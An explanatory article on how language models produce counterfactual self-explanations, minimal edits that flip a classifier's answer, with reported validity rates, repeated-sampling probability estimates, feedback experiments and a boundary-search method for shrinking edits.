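In 2024, Randl and colleagues argued that every edit needs its own check, after finding that validity varied widely between two tasks. In one, three small models sorted 200 titles of official food recalls into six hazard categories, such as biological, chemical and allergen. In the other, they classified 200 short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers asked for a version of each text that would flip the model's classification while changing as few words as possible.

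The table gives validity, then the similarity of the valid edits to the original. The similarity score counts matching words in the same order, and 1 means the texts are identical.

| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11%, 0.95 | 39%, 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 41%, 0.94 | 95%, 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29%, 0.97 | 94%, 0.85 |

On food recalls, all three models could find the important word but often failed to edit it in a way that changed the answer. The Gemma models tended to bold "salmonella" instead of replacing it. Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the answer stayed the same. The request did not specify a new class for the edited text, and Randl and colleagues suggest that naming one could raise validity.

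On film reviews, Gemma 7B and Llama flipped their answers about equally often, but Llama kept much more of the original text.

### How many tries it takes

A year later, in *Mind the Gap*, Randl et al. extended the work to three tasks and to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They again found that many edits don't change the model's answer. To address this, they sampled several candidates at a high temperature and tested each one, and they introduced a formula to estimate how many tries it will take to get a valid edit. The high temperature matters because at a temperature of zero, a model normally writes the same edit every time it gets the same request.

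On average, sampling was 16 times as fast as SHAP, a standard method that scores each word's influence on the answer. SHAP is slow because it runs the model on many versions of a text with different words hidden. Sampling returns only one edited text, so SHAP's list of scores may still suit someone who wants to know about every word. Sampling may also take very long on some inputs, even if it is fast on average.

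The simplest estimate of the number of tries assumes that each one succeeds independently with the same probability p. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one valid edit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Mayne and colleagues found that about 15% of Llama 3.3 70B's edits on income were valid under the minimal prompt. At that rate, the chance that every try fails is 5.4% after 18 tries and 4.6% after 19, so it takes 19 tries to have at least a 95% chance of getting a valid edit. The next table adds three other results, of which the one for o3 also comes from the minimal prompt.

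| Validity of one try | Where it occurred | Tries for a 95% chance | Average tries until one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Gemma 2B, food recalls | 26 | 9.1 |
| 15% | Llama 3.3 70B, income | 19 | 6.7 |
| 40% | o3, house prices | 6 | 2.5 |
| 94% | Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 2 | 1.1 |

Each try takes two runs of the model, one to write the edit and one to test it, so even the 19 tries for Llama take only 38 short runs.

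### Inputs that defeat every try

These numbers are too optimistic if some inputs are harder than others. A validity of 15% could mean that every input has a 15% chance on each try, or that 15% of the inputs always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 19 tries work no better than one. If half the inputs have a 30% chance and the other half have none, the average is again 15%, but 19 tries produce a valid edit for only about half of all inputs.

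The error always goes in this direction because, for more than one try, the curve (1 − p)ⁿ bends upwards, so its average over inputs with different p is higher than its value at the average p. A careful estimate needs a separate p for each input. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), which analyses repeated sampling in general, defines the chance of success separately for each question and lets it vary with temperature.

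Llama's food recalls show how every try can fail on the same input. Suppose the model replaces "salmonella" with "e. coli" on the first try, "listeria" on the second and "botulism" on the third. The high temperature has produced different edits, but they all describe biological hazards. More samples won't help much until the request specifies a different kind of hazard.

Small edits to tables could fail in the same way. In the earlier invented example, a rule that cuts every house by 500 square feet has a validity of 10%. The formula predicts that 29 tries would raise this to 95%, but the rule proposes the same edit to a given house each time, so its validity stays at 10%. A real model at a high temperature would vary its proposals more, but its valid small edits come mostly from rows near the decision boundary, so it may keep failing on rows farther away. The averages that Mayne and colleagues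 report don't show how many rows would still have no valid edit after every try.

In the *iFlip* experiments by Wang and colleagues, language models edited texts to change the answers of a separate classifier, BERT. One task was to edit a passage so that its logical relation to a statement changed. Qwen3 32B succeeded 45% of the time with a single request. At that rate, at least one of two independent tries would succeed about 70% of the time. Yet when the model could keep trying, and was told after each failure how confident BERT was, it succeeded only 47% of the time. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but the model seems to have failed repeatedly on many of these passages.

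Wang and colleagues also found that each extra round of attempts added fewer successes than the last. This would happen even if all inputs were equally hard, because fewer inputs are left to succeed in each round. The success rate among the remaining inputs would better show whether some are harder. It would stay level if all inputs were equally hard and fall if the easier ones succeeded first.

### Telling the model that its edit failed

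A tester can also return the failed edit to the model and ask for a better one. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback to send with it, including BERT's confidence in its current answer, a list of the words that influenced BERT most, and a critique written by the language model that made the edit. For Qwen on the difficult passages, critiques raised validity to 60%, while the word lists left it at 44% to 46%.

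Critiques might help because they contain useful information, or only because they push the model to try something different. A control experiment supports the second explanation. Wang and colleagues gave OLMo2 7B lists of random words, which contain no information about BERT. The table shows validity after repeated attempts.

| Feedback to OLMo2 7B | Film reviews | News topics | Editing the passage | Editing the statement |
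|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 74% | 51% | 78% |
| Random words | 97% | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| BERT's confidence | 96% | 78% | 66% | 83% |
| Written critique | 98% | 74% | 64% | 77% |

Averaged over the four tasks, random words raised validity by 5 points, slightly more than critiques did. Only BERT's confidence raised it more, by 6 points. Wang and colleagues reasonably call the gains from random feedback modest, but the gains from real feedback were hardly larger. These results come from one small model, and the result for Qwen suggests that critiques may sometimes help more.

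Writing critiques also takes time that the model could use for more attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With equal compute, repeated sampling beat two well-known methods in which a model reviews and revises its own answers. In tests of one of these methods, the smallest model judged its first answer correct on every question, so it never revised anything.

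A fresh-context test avoids that failure because the model never has to judge its own edit. Wang and colleagues also tested Causal What-Ifs, a method in which a model reflects on its edits and revises them, without outside feedback and without stopping at the first one that works. Its validity averaged 57% over the three language models and four tasks, compared with 48% for a single plain request and 78% for *iFlip* with written critiques.

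### Closing in on the boundary

The first valid edit isn't necessarily small, so the tester could collect several and keep the one closest to the original input. Failed edits are useful too. If a small change fails and a larger change to the same feature works, the answer must change somewhere between them. The tester can then repeatedly halve the gap without asking the model to propose another edit.

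The model prices the earlier house of 8,000 square feet above $1,500,000. Suppose that, with everything else unchanged, an edit to 7,500 square feet fails and an edit to 2,000 works. As before, suppose the nearest house with the answer "below" has 6,000 square feet.

| Test | Area (sq ft) | Answer | The answer changes between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | Below | 4,500 and 7,500 |
| 2 | 6,000 | Below | 6,000 and 7,500 |
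| 3 | 6,500 | Above | 6,000 and 6,500 |

Three tests are enough to replace an edit that overshot by 4,000 square feet with one that doesn't overshoot. For a feature with 20 possible values, five tests are always enough to find where the answer changes, if the answers at the two ends differ and the answer changes only once along the feature. The change must fall in one of the 19 gaps between neighbouring values, and five halvings can distinguish up to 32.

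Age in the income table may break that condition. Suppose a model predicts a high income for everyone from 30 to 67 and a low income for anyone younger or older. Asked to lower the prediction for a 40-year-old, it proposes changing the age to 96, which works. Halving the gap between 40 and 96 leads to 68, a change of 28 years. This result is valid, but it isn't the minimal counterfactual, because the search never tests 29, which is only 11 years away.

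Edits that change several features need an extra test of whether every change is necessary. In the printed example, DeepSeek-R1 70B cut the area to 2,000 square feet and removed two bathrooms and a floor. The tester can restore the bathrooms and the floor one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the edit valid. The result may depend on the order of restoration, and a different combination of changes might be even smaller.

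The same approach works for text. The edit that replaced "dull", "predictable" and "failed" with "engaging", "enjoyable" and "managed" has only six partial versions, three with one of the new words and three with two. Testing all six would show whether "managed" alone was enough to change the answer, but not whether a word the model never proposed would also have been enough. An edit with 20 changes has more than a million partial versions, so the tester would have to undo changes one by one instead.

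This suggests starting with the unconstrained prompt. Its edits to the tables were nearly always valid, so one request and one test will usually yield an edit that changes the model's answer. Shrinking that edit should often take less computation than sampling small edits that each have a 15% chance of being valid, and it may get closer to the boundary. The answers Mayne and colleagues already collected would be enough to compare the two strategies without running any model again.

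In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues also use a model's own explanations as starting points for a search. Their models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They report that the resulting explanations are about as good as those from established methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

### Where the reliability comes from

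Sampling more edits makes it more likely that a bad one will pass the test by chance. Suppose the model answers with some randomness and gives the target answer to a certain kind of bad edit 5% of the time. If the tester tries 19 such edits, there is a 62% chance that at least one will pass. The tester should therefore use a high temperature to write edits and a low one to test them, and should test the chosen edit again.

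With that precaution, the user can trust what the edit shows about the model's behaviour. If every try fails, the user learns that too, as with a search algorithm. The model needs no self-knowledge for either benefit. If it answers "above" for half the houses in a table, even a house picked at random has a 50% chance of being a valid edit, and five random picks have a 97% chance of including at least one.

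Randl and colleagues had a similar view of their 2024 results. They think self-explanations succeed because models imitate human judgement. They say valid edits don't necessarily explain a model's internal processes, but think they can show whether the model has understood its task. Kalyvas and colleagues likewise treat self-generated edits as evidence of what a model relies on, but not as direct access to its reasoning.

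A valid edit is equally informative whether it took one try or twenty, because the test is the same, but a success on the twentieth try is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a success on the first. If a study reports only how often sampling eventually succeeds, readers can't tell whether the model predicts its own answers well or just guesses many times. Researchers also need to measure how often the first edit is valid and compare that with how often random edits are valid.
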